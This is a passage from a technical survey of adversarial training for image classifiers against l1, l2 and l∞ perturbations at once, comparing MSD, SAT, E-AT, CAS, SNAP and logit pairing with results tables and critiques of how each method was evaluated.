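MSD is greedy: it keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss now, even if another would lead to a higher loss later. In the example, it fails if the l1 step size is halved from 2 to 1. The first iteration again ends at (1, 1). In the second, the l1 candidate is now (2, 1), with a loss of 12, so MSD keeps the l∞ candidate (2, 2), whose loss is 14. From (2, 2), the l1 step leads back to (2, 1) after projection, and MSD rejects it again. Accepting that temporary drop in loss would have let later steps reach (2.5, 0.5) and then (3, 0). MSD instead finishes with the same perturbation as MAX.

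Switching norms also becomes harder as the attack goes on, especially when the input has many values. Suppose MSD takes l∞ steps of 0.003 on a CIFAR-10 image and every value keeps moving in the same direction. The perturbation has an l1 size of 9.2 after one step, which fits the l1 budget of 12, but it exceeds the budget after two. Once every value has changed by 0.03, the l1 size is 92, so projecting an l1 candidate removes most of the perturbation. If the l1 step adds 0.1 to ten values, projection leaves those ten at about 0.10 and cuts all the others from 0.03 to less than 0.004. The loss will usually fall, even if further l1 steps would eventually raise it above its earlier level.

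Single-norm attacks are not guaranteed to find the highest loss either. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD training the standard defence, describes the attacker's problem as maximising a highly non-concave function, which has many local maxima. In its experiments, PGD was restarted from many random points in the l∞ ball. The loss levelled off after a few iterations and the maxima had similar values, so missing the best one may make little difference. But those experiments covered a single convex ball. The union of the three balls is not convex, as Croce and Hein point out, and maxima in different balls can differ widely, as they do in the example.

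In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) object that MSD uses only one norm for the whole image at each iteration. They also state that its perturbations are good for training but do little to lower an existing model's accuracy. If so, MSD's benefit cannot come only from finding more harmful perturbations than separate attacks do.

Their alternative chooses a norm for each pixel. On one adversarially trained ImageNet network, it cut accuracy to 39.4%, compared with 47.0% for AutoAttack under l∞. But it projects the pixels assigned to each norm separately and allows each group that norm's full radius, so the combined perturbation can lie outside all three balls, which MSD never allows. The two accuracies therefore measure resistance to different threat models.

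### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Schott and colleagues (2019) had claimed that adversarial training overfits to one norm and that robustness to several needs a more complex kind of model. To answer this claim, Maini and colleagues used standard networks. For MNIST, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters) and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, for 15 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs. MSD ran for 100 iterations per image on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

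They tested each network on the first 1,000 test images with 15 attacks: four under l∞, eight under l2 and three under l1. These included PGD in every norm and several gradient-free attacks. They restarted nearly all the attacks ten times from random points and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The radii for (l∞, l2, l1) were (0.3, 2, 10) on MNIST and (0.03, 0.5, 12) on CIFAR-10.

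| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AVG | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, MAX | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

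MSD has the highest union accuracy on both datasets, by 16.3 points on MNIST and 6.4 on CIFAR-10. AVG is better under l∞ on MNIST and slightly better under l1 and l2 on CIFAR-10, but on each dataset it is much weaker than MSD under another norm. MSD loses little clean accuracy on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower than AVG's.

Gradient masking explains part of the MNIST gap. The AVG network kept 66.5% accuracy under l1 PGD but only 45.4% under the Pointwise attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions. The MSD network kept 70.4% under PGD and 70.7% under the Pointwise attack, so this comparison gives no evidence that its l1 robustness depends on misleading gradient attacks.

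The l1 results on CIFAR-10 come from weaker tests. Of the three l1 attacks, the two that use no gradients left the MSD network with 69.7% and 73.9% accuracy, so nearly all the loss in accuracy came from l1 PGD, which takes the same kind of step as the training attack. A stronger l1 attack could lower every method's l1 accuracy and change their order. In slides about the work, Maini and colleagues note that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) reproduced the results on both datasets. But when Croce and Hein later trained a ResNet-18 with each method and tested it with APGD, MSD and MAX had nearly the same union accuracy, at 43.9% and 44.0%.

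Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with the published results of Tramèr and Boneh. On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 52.4% for MAX. On CIFAR-10, with a wide ResNet and the smaller l∞ and l1 radii, MSD reached 63.2%, compared with 61.1% for MAX and 59.4% for AVG. Maini and colleagues ran this comparison without random restarts because they believed the earlier tests had used none, but Tramèr and Boneh had run PGD and SLIDE with 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

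The comparison therefore favours MSD. Maini and colleagues estimate that ten restarts lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points, which is more than MSD's lead over MAX on CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network scored 65.2% in this comparison, but the same network scored 58.4% in their own, more thorough tests.

### Balancing the norms with step sizes

Maini and colleagues claim that MSD is easier to tune than MAX and AVG, as well as having the highest union accuracy. On MNIST they trained each method with all 24 combinations of four l1 step sizes, two l2 step sizes and three l∞ step sizes. In their slides, they say that MSD is less sensitive to such changes, while the results of MAX and AVG could vary widely with the settings and the dataset. MSD also needed none of the adjustments they made for the other two methods, such as stopping early or training at a different radius from the one used in testing.

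Increasing the step size for one norm makes MSD select that norm more often, because MSD compares the candidates after a single step and a longer step usually raises the loss more. In MAX and AVG, step sizes affect how well each attack searches its own ball, and once an attack has converged, a somewhat larger or smaller step makes little difference.

On CIFAR-10, MSD used step sizes of 0.003 for l∞, 0.02 for l2 and 1 for l1. To first order, an l∞ step from a perturbation of zero raises the loss by 0.003 times the sum of the 3,072 absolute gradient entries, or about 9.2 times their mean. The l1 step raises it by the mean of the k largest absolute entries. The l1 step therefore raises the loss more than the l∞ step only if those k entries average more than 9.2 times the overall mean.

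This is close to the right threshold for the complete attacks. With a linear loss, a full l∞ attack raises the loss by 92 times the mean entry and a full l1 attack by roughly 12 times the average of the largest entries, so they are equally strong when that average is about 7.7 times the mean. An l1 step size of 0.1 would move the first-step threshold to 92. MSD would then start with an l∞ step even on many images where the l1 attack is several times stronger.

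A natural starting point is thus to make each step the same fraction of its radius. The settings that Maini and colleagues chose depart from this on both datasets:

| Step size as a share of the radius | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 5% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 4% | 8.3% |

The larger relative l1 step on MNIST fits the difficulty they had with MAX training, which drifted towards l∞ robustness on that dataset. They also looked at the threshold filters that networks learn when trained against l∞ on MNIST. Changing the relative step sizes reduced the number of these filters in MSD networks and improved accuracy against attacks that use only the classifier's decisions. With MAX and AVG, tripling the l∞ step size hardly changed the filters, so they adjusted the radii, the restarts and the length of training instead. They caution that the number of filters does not consistently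 predict how robust a network is.

Removing the l2 step from MSD on MNIST reduced accuracy under PGD less than might be expected, by about 2 points for l2 and 1 point for l1 and l∞. The l2 step therefore contributed a little to robustness under all three norms, but most of the l2 robustness came from training on the other two.

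## Sampling one norm per batch

MSD shares one backward pass among the norms, but it still takes about twice as much computation as training on a single norm. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) avoided the extra computation with stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which runs one attack per batch with a randomly chosen norm. Croce and Hein later stopped sampling l2 and made the probabilities of the other norms depend on the classifier's current errors. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), can fine-tune a network that resists one norm to resist all three within a few passes through the data.

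### Stochastic adversarial training

For each batch, SAT picks one attack uniformly at random, perturbs every image in the batch with it, and updates the weights on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, one pass through the 50,000 training images takes 391 batches, so with three norms, SAT uses each for about 130 batches. In 30 passes, it perturbs each image about ten times under each norm.

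Madaan and colleagues give two arguments for sampling one norm per batch. First, training takes the same amount of computation however many attacks the set contains. They conjecture that training has to cover the whole threat model but need not use all the perturbations at once. Second, they argue that random switching prevents overfitting to one type of perturbation, and they expect this to help both convergence and generalisation.

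The argument about training time holds if the attacks take about equally long. If the l1 attack needs more steps than the others, SAT's training time is the average of the single-norm methods' times. The second argument is a reason to prefer SAT to single-norm training, but not to AVG, which also trains on every norm. Any benefit over AVG would have to come from the randomness itself.

Madaan and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. They used the usual l∞ and l2 radii but a smaller-than-usual l1 radius of about 7.8, and ran each method three times.

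| Training | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 union | Hours | SVHN average | SVHN union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 54.6% | 35.0% | 5.5 | 51.0% | 26.2% | 7.6 |
| AVG | 53.7% | 34.1% | 16.9 | 45.9% | 20.4% | 24.1 |
| MAX | 54.1% | 39.7% | 16.3 | 44.7% | 28.8% | 22.7 |
| MSD | 53.6% | 42.7% | 16.7 | 44.0% | 34.1% | 23.7 |

SAT took a third of AVG's time and did slightly better on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it led by 5.1 points in average accuracy and 5.8 in union accuracy. This fits the idea that randomness helps, though AVG's union accuracy on SVHN varied by 2.7 points between runs. MAX and MSD had higher union accuracy than SAT on both datasets. Madaan and colleagues conclude that SAT by itself saves time but does not improve robustness. They built a larger method on it that adds a learned noise generator and a loss that penalises inconsistent outputs.

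### Why SAT behaves like AVG

Madaan and colleagues describe SAT as a drastic simplification of AVG, and a short calculation makes the connection exact. Fix the weights and the batch, and let G_k be the gradient of the batch's mean loss under attack k with respect to the weights. AVG updates the weights with the mean of these gradients. SAT updates them with a single gradient G_K, where K is equally likely to be any of the n attacks. Its expected value is

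$$\mathbb{E}[G_K]=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\,G_k=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{AVG}}$$

On average, then, SAT takes the same step as AVG. It also has AVG's main weakness, because it gives no extra weight to the norm under which the network does worst. The difference is the noise that the draw adds, whose average squared size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G_K-\bar G\|^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|G_k-\bar G\|^2$$

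where Ḡ is the mean gradient. The noise is zero if all the attacks give the same gradient and grows as their gradients diverge.

In the earlier linear example with weights (3, 1, 1), AVG lowers the weights in proportion to (0.71, 0.24, 0.24). SAT lowers them in proportion to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.63, 0.21, 0.21) or (1, 0, 0), depending on which norm it draws. SAT's gradient typically differs from AVG's by 0.36, nearly half the length of AVG's gradient (0.79).

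Momentum reduces this noise because the optimiser combines gradients from several recent batches. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, each update depends mainly on the last ten or so batches, which will usually include all three norms. Larger batches do not reduce the noise, because every image in a batch shares the same norm.

The equality holds for one step, at the same weights and with the same attacks. Over a whole training run, the noise can lead to different weights. Batch normalisation also breaks the equality slightly. It rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch, so the gradient depends on which perturbed images share a batch.

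### E-AT's sampling rule

E-AT chooses between only two attacks, l1 and l∞. Let rerr_p be the running share of training images that the network misclassifies under the attack in norm p. The probability of choosing that norm for the next batch is

$$\Pr(p)=\frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

E-AT computes each running average only from the batches on which it has already run that attack, so the rule needs no extra attacks. The averages reset at the start of each epoch.

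Croce and Hein's l∞-trained ResNet-18 starts with 48.1% accuracy under l∞ and 7.7% under l1, so its errors are 51.9% and 92.3%. If the training errors are similar to these test errors, the probability of choosing l1 is 92.3/(92.3 + 51.9), or 64%. About 250 of the 391 batches in an epoch would then use l1, and the rest would use l∞. After three epochs of E-AT, the network has 44.3% accuracy under l∞ and 48.7% under l1, and the probability of choosing l1 has fallen to 48%.

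The rule therefore trains more often on the norm with the higher error and samples the two norms more equally as their errors converge. Croce and Hein chose it because the worst norm largely determines the error on the union. But the shift is moderate. If every image fails under one norm and half fail under the other, the first norm gets two thirds of the batches. MAX would always use the norm with the higher loss for each image.

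The expected gradient shows where this puts E-AT. If the errors were proportional to the average losses L₁ and L∞, the expected gradient would be

$$\frac{L_1\nabla L_1+L_\infty\nabla L_\infty}{L_1+L_\infty}$$

E-AT's expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of L₁² + L∞². Squaring gives the larger loss more influence than a plain sum does, but the smaller loss still counts, so E-AT's objective lies roughly between those of AVG and MAX.

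Croce and Hein tested the rule by fine-tuning (continuing to train) three ResNet-18 networks, each robust under one norm, for three epochs with each method. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuning method | Start: l∞-trained | Start: l2-trained | Start: l1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| SAT | 41.0% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| AVG | 40.6% | 36.8% | 38.5% |
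| E-AT, equal probabilities | 42.2% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| MAX | 42.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| MSD | 42.6% | 39.0% | 41.5% |

SAT and AVG differ by at most 0.4 points, as their equal expected gradients would suggest. The comparison is imperfect because Croce and Hein used APGD for SAT training and simpler attacks for AVG.

Most of E-AT's lead over SAT comes from dropping l2. Sampling l1 and l∞ with equal probability beats SAT by 1.2 to 1.7 points. The error-based probabilities add 0.7 points for the l1-trained network, 0.5 for the l2-trained one and nothing for the l∞-trained one. Repeated runs vary by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Croce and Hein suggest that these probabilities help the l1-trained network most because l∞ is the hardest norm on CIFAR-10 and that network starts with little l∞ robustness. MAX matches E-AT or beats it by up to 1.2 points, but each of its epochs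 takes almost three times as long.

### Why training may not need l2 attacks

Dropping l2 looks risky because the largest l2 ball that fits inside the union of the l1 and l∞ balls has a radius of only about 0.22, less than the 0.5 used for l2. For example, changing one value by slightly more than 8/255 and every other value by about 0.0039 exceeds both the l∞ and l1 limits but has an l2 norm of only 0.22. A classifier could resist every l1 and l∞ attack within those limits and still fail under an l2 attack of that size.

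*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) showed that affine classifiers, whose scores are linear apart from a constant, cannot fail in this way. The argument uses the convex hull of the two balls, which contains every weighted average of a perturbation from one ball and one from the other. An affine classifier with two classes has a flat decision boundary. If both balls lie on the same side of it, so does every average of their points, and the guarantee extends to the whole hull.

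Consider a perturbation that changes one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 and all the others by 0.0085. Its l2 length is 0.48, within the usual limit, but it lies outside both the l1 and l∞ balls. It is also the average of two permitted perturbations:

- an l∞ perturbation that changes the first value by 0.031 and every other value by 0.017
- an l1 perturbation that changes the first value by 0.169 and nothing else

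With an affine classifier, the average of two perturbations changes the score by the average of their separate effects, so if neither perturbation changes the label, their average doesn't either.

The size of the l2 ball inside the hull follows from an inequality that also explained why MAX never chose l2 in the earlier linear example. Suppose the score must fall by m before the label changes, and let w be the classifier's weights. An l∞ attack lowers the score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, and an l1 attack by at most ε1‖w‖∞. If the classifier resists both attacks, then

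$$\|w\|_2^2\;\le\;\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty\;<\;\frac{m}{\varepsilon_\infty}\cdot\frac{m}{\varepsilon_1}$$

An l2 attack lowers the score by at most ε2‖w‖₂, which is less than m as long as ε2 is no larger than √(ε1ε∞). At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, this is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61. The exact radius of the largest l2 ball in the hull is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

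where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. The term with α hardly changes the result here, although Croce and Hein give the radius as 0.6178. Either value is above the test radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, their radii of 4/255 for l∞ and 255 for l1 give almost exactly 2, the l2 radius they used for testing. On MNIST, the hull covers an l2 radius of only about 1.7 when tests use 2, and E-AT trained from scratch is weaker there under l2.

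For neural networks, the extension from the two balls to their hull is only a conjecture. Croce and Hein argue that it is plausible because ReLU networks are piecewise affine, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are affine within each one. But the averaging argument no longer applies when two perturbations fall in different regions.

To test the conjecture, Croce and Hein fine-tuned the l∞-trained ResNet-18 with several pairs of radii. They kept the product of ε∞ and ε1 constant, so the hull always contained nearly the same l2 ball. The pairs ranged from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24, which raised the radius of the largest l2 ball in the union from 0.13 to 0.44. Accuracy fell in much the same way for every pair as the l2 perturbation radius increased, whereas l2 robustness should have varied widely if only the union mattered. Croce and Hein attribute the small differences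 between pairs to clean accuracy.

This supports the convex-hull explanation, but every network in the experiment started from the same weights and trained for only three epochs. The starting network already had 59.8% accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, so the shared starting weights may explain some of the similarity.

Other results support this. When Croce and Hein recorded which norm MAX and MSD selected during training, both used l∞ three to four times as often as l1 and almost never used l2. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted E-AT's method to compare optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. A ResNet-18 they trained from scratch with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on randomly chosen l∞ and l1 attacks reached 64.9% accuracy under l2, close to the 65.5% of a network trained on l2 itself. Networks trained only on l∞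 or only on l1 reached 58.2% and 59.2%, so the combination gave more l2 robustness than either norm separately, as the convex-hull argument predicts.

Yan and colleagues also found that long training can undo the benefit. The network's union accuracy fell from 40.4% at its best checkpoint to 35.1% after 100 epochs. In a similar ImageNet run with a ResNet-50, union accuracy fell from 20.2% to 7.8%. They chose the best checkpoint by its l∞ robustness on a small validation set.

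### Fine-tuning large networks with E-AT

Sampling keeps the computation per epoch low, and fine-tuning reduces the number of epochs. Croce and Hein combined the two to work with networks that would need a great deal of computation to train from scratch against several norms. They fine-tuned for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten after each third of the training.

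The largest CIFAR-10 network was a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained against l∞ perturbations. Three epochs of E-AT raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. The table gives the change in accuracy under each norm for this network and four others. XCiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Network and original training | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, l∞ | 65.6% → 54.3% | 66.9% → 78.2% | 8.1% → 58.3% | 8.1% → 51.2% |
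| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, l2 | 43.1% → 51.9% | 81.7% → 79.2% | 34.6% → 58.8% | 32.4% → 49.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l∞ | 29.8% → 27.3% | 17.7% → 41.1% | 0.0% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 21.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l2 | 25.0% → 26.7% | 40.5% → 41.0% | 14.0% → 25.4% | 13.5% → 23.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, l∞ | 41.7% → 36.4% | 45.3% → 51.3% | 2.7% → 28.4% | 2.7% → 26.7% |

After fine-tuning, the l∞-trained WideResNet lost 11.3 points of accuracy under l∞ attacks but gained 50.2 under l1. It also gained 11.3 points under l2, although neither its original training nor the fine-tuning used l2 attacks. Its final l2 accuracy of 78.2% is only 3.5 points below that of the network trained on l2.

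Much of the 51.2% comes from the network's size and earlier training. The original training had used extra images, and the fine-tuning drew on a set of 500,000 of them. The same three epochs raised a smaller ResNet-50, trained without extra data, from 5.0% to 43.4%. Three epochs of fine-tuning on the WideResNet still took more than eight hours.

The starting network also needs some robustness. When Croce and Hein applied three epochs of E-AT to a ResNet-18 with no adversarial training, its union accuracy reached only 29.8% and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. After 15 epochs, it had 40.0% union and 76.0% clean accuracy, compared with 43.2% and 84.6% for the l∞-trained ResNet-18.

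Most of the improvement comes early. For the l∞-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the first epoch raised union accuracy to 42.8%, 0.6 points below the result after three epochs. This suggests that adversarial training under one norm gives the network features that are useful against the others, though Croce and Hein did not examine the features directly.

On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised the l∞-trained ResNet-50 from 0% to 21.7% union accuracy, while one epoch of SAT raised it to 19.4%. Starting from the l2-trained network, E-AT reached 23.1% and SAT reached 21.1%. E-AT's clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower than SAT's in both cases.

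However, the two methods used different amounts of computation. The l1 attack ran for three times as many steps as the others, so an ImageNet epoch took about 20 hours with l1 and 6 hours with l∞ or l2. An epoch of E-AT took 13.5 hours, while SAT would average about 10.7 because it uses the faster attacks on two thirds of its batches. Some of E-AT's two-point lead may therefore come from longer epochs with more l1 training.

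### Choosing the attack with a bandit algorithm

E-AT's probabilities depend only on how often each attack succeeds. They don't account for how quickly training on an attack improves robustness to it, or whether that training harms robustness to other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), a rule that estimates both effects.

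CAS treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among several slot machines. The gambler has to try each machine often enough to learn its payoff while mostly playing the best ones. Here, each attack is a machine, and the payoff is the improvement in robustness after training on it.

The reward R_v for attack v has two parts. The first is the recent trend in the loss under that attack, measured as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the loss over the attack's latest uses. A faster fall gives a higher reward. The second part estimates how training on v affects the loss under other attacks. Whenever CAS uses another attack k again, it compares the new loss with the loss at k's previous use and divides the change among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often it used each one. R_v falls if training on v seems to raise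 the loss under other attacks.

CAS turns the reward into a score and makes the sampling probability proportional to the score, multiplied by a weight that the user sets for each attack:

$$\text{score}_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

Here N_v is the number of times CAS has used attack v, N is the total for all attacks, and α sets the weight of the reward. The second term favours attacks that CAS has rarely used, because their rewards are uncertain.

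Suppose two attacks have equal user weights and α is 10, as in the main experiments. CAS has used the first attack 100 times and the second 25 times, and their rewards are 0.02 and −0.01. The reward terms are 1.22 and 0.90, and the exploration terms are 0.31 and 0.62. The second attack's larger bonus for uncertainty offsets its lower reward, so both scores come to about 1.53 and the next draw is almost even.

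The theory behind CAS concerns how far the weights can safely move while training on one attack. If the weights move by Δθ, a second-order approximation shows that the average robust loss over two attacks still falls as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where R_avg is that average loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient for the current attack, and λ_max is the largest curvature of R_avg. The safe distance shrinks as the two gradients diverge or the curvature rises. This gives a reason to switch attacks often instead of training on one for a long time, but SAT and E-AT also switch often.

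Wang, Wei and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance to the best weights shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The proof assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which deep networks do not have, and a learning rate that falls over time, whereas the experiments kept it fixed. It also requires the same weights to be optimal for every set of sampling probabilities that CAS uses, which removes much of the conflict between attacks that CAS is meant to manage. The proof applies to SAT as well, so it gives no reason to prefer CAS.

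Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten epochs against 21 attacks. Three were l1, l2 and l∞ attacks, and the others included fog, blur, image compression and elastic distortion. They gave each norm-based attack a weight of 6 and each of the others a weight of 1. The comparison included PCGrad, which computes a gradient for every attack and removes the parts that conflict. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five runs, and each method's fine-tuning time, averaged over three datasets.

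| Method | Clean | Weighted average, 21 attacks | Average, three norms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 84.6% | 51.4% | 53.8% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 2,391 s |
| AVG | 84.6% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 84.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 47,824 s |
| CAS | 85.3% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 2,408 s |

CAS beat SAT by only 0.4 points on the weighted average, about the size of the variation between runs. It was 0.9 points worse on the three norms, so its advantage came from the other attacks, where it averaged 50.7% to SAT's 49.0%. The gain was larger on SVHN, where the weights favoured snow, fog and blur and CAS had a weighted average of 57.8% to SAT's 55.9%. Without the side-effect term, CAS fell to 55.8% on SVHN, about level with SAT, so the gain there depended on that term.

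Wang, Wei and colleagues report no union accuracy, so their results do not show whether CAS helps against an attacker who chooses the worst norm for each image. For l1, l2 and l∞ alone, CAS had a lower average than SAT on CIFAR-10. It had a slightly higher one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes (29.2% against 28.7%), but that lead is about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a fixed rotation through the attacks had the highest average over the three norms, at 54.0%. Sampling saves more time as the number of attacks grows. SAT and AVG had almost identical robust accuracy, but with 21 attacks AVG took about 20 times as long.

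### Adding learned noise to l∞ training

*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) introduces SNAP, another way to keep training fast. SNAP trains on l∞ attacks alone and adds random noise to every input. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose occasional large values make it most helpful against l1 attacks. Every ten epochs, SNAP runs l2 attacks on a fifth of the training data and shifts more of the noise to the input values that those attacks change most. This adds about 10% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, SNAP raised a ResNet-18's union accuracy from 15.0% to 35.6% with ordinary l∞ training, and from 19.7% to 41.2% with TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 12.6% to 32.4%, but at l∞ and l1 radii of 2/255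 and 72, far smaller than those in Croce and Hein's tests. Because the network's output is random, Patil and colleagues averaged it over eight noise samples at each step of their PGD attacks. This makes the test fairer, but PGD can still overstate robustness to l1 attacks, where SNAP gains most.

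## Pairing the outputs produced under different norms

The methods so far differ in which perturbed images they train on. Pairing also trains the classifier to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image, such as its l∞-perturbed and l1-perturbed versions. The outputs compared can be the logits, which are the classifier's raw class scores, or the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them.

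Similar logits guarantee similar losses. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. Its Euclidean length never exceeds √2. If z₁ and z∞ are the logits for the two versions, then

$$\big|\ell(z_1,y)-\ell(z_\infty,y)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\;\|z_1-z_\infty\|_2$$

For example, if the logits are 0.1 apart, the losses differ by at most 0.14. A classifier with a low loss on one version then also has a low loss on the other. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) applies this idea to classifiers that must learn to resist new attacks over time. It shows theoretically that limiting how far attacks move the logits can help balance performance across attacks.

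The inequality covers only the perturbations that the attacks find. When researchers first tried pairing, it looked much more effective than it was because their attacks were too weak.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, worked with l∞ attacks only and paired each clean image x_i with its attacked version x̃_i. Their loss is

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

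where J is the ordinary classification loss on both the clean and the attacked images, f_θ gives the logits, m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a cat and its perturbed copy are both cats. It contains no information that the copy resembles this particular cat more than other cats, and Kannan and colleagues expected the extra term to supply it.

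On ImageNet, with an l∞ radius of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy with pairing and 3.9% without it. They also tried two variants that need no attacks during training and so add almost no computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

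The ImageNet attacks ran for at most 10 steps and were targeted, meaning that they succeeded only if the network predicted one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran targeted PGD for up to 1,000 steps on an ImageNet model that Kannan's group had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the target class on 98.6% of the images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

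Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more models on three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack up to 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on the other datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD with default settings and under their strongest attack. "Half adversarial" training uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

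| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Half adversarial, with adversarial pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
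| Fully adversarial, with adversarial pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low partly because the l∞ radius was 16/255, twice the usual value. The two variants that needed little compute gave almost no robustness on any dataset. Adversarial pairing added 1.7 to 4.1 points to half adversarial training, but it made little difference to fully adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST. Each test used 1,000 images, so the gain of 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet is two images. Mosbach and colleagues also could not tell whether the larger gains reflected real robustness or a loss that was hard to maximize even with their strongest attack.

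### Why the early results were misleading

Both groups plotted the loss around individual images and found that pairing could make it bumpier, with many local maxima where PGD can get stuck, an effect called gradient masking. Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks on the paired network needed more steps than attacks on an undefended one but eventually succeeded about as often.

They also pointed out that the classification loss included clean images, whereas standard adversarial training uses only attacked ones, and that the training attacks were targeted. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one wrong class, so it does not look for the perturbation that most increases the loss for the correct class.

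The clean images are unlikely to be the main cause. Mosbach and colleagues trained some networks to classify only clean images and used the attacked versions just for pairing. Under the strongest attack, these networks kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, roughly matching or exceeding the adversarially trained networks. Networks trained the same way kept only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet, where the training attacks were targeted. This comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting because the dataset also changed, but the group's further experiments confirmed that untargeted attacks make adversarial training more effective.

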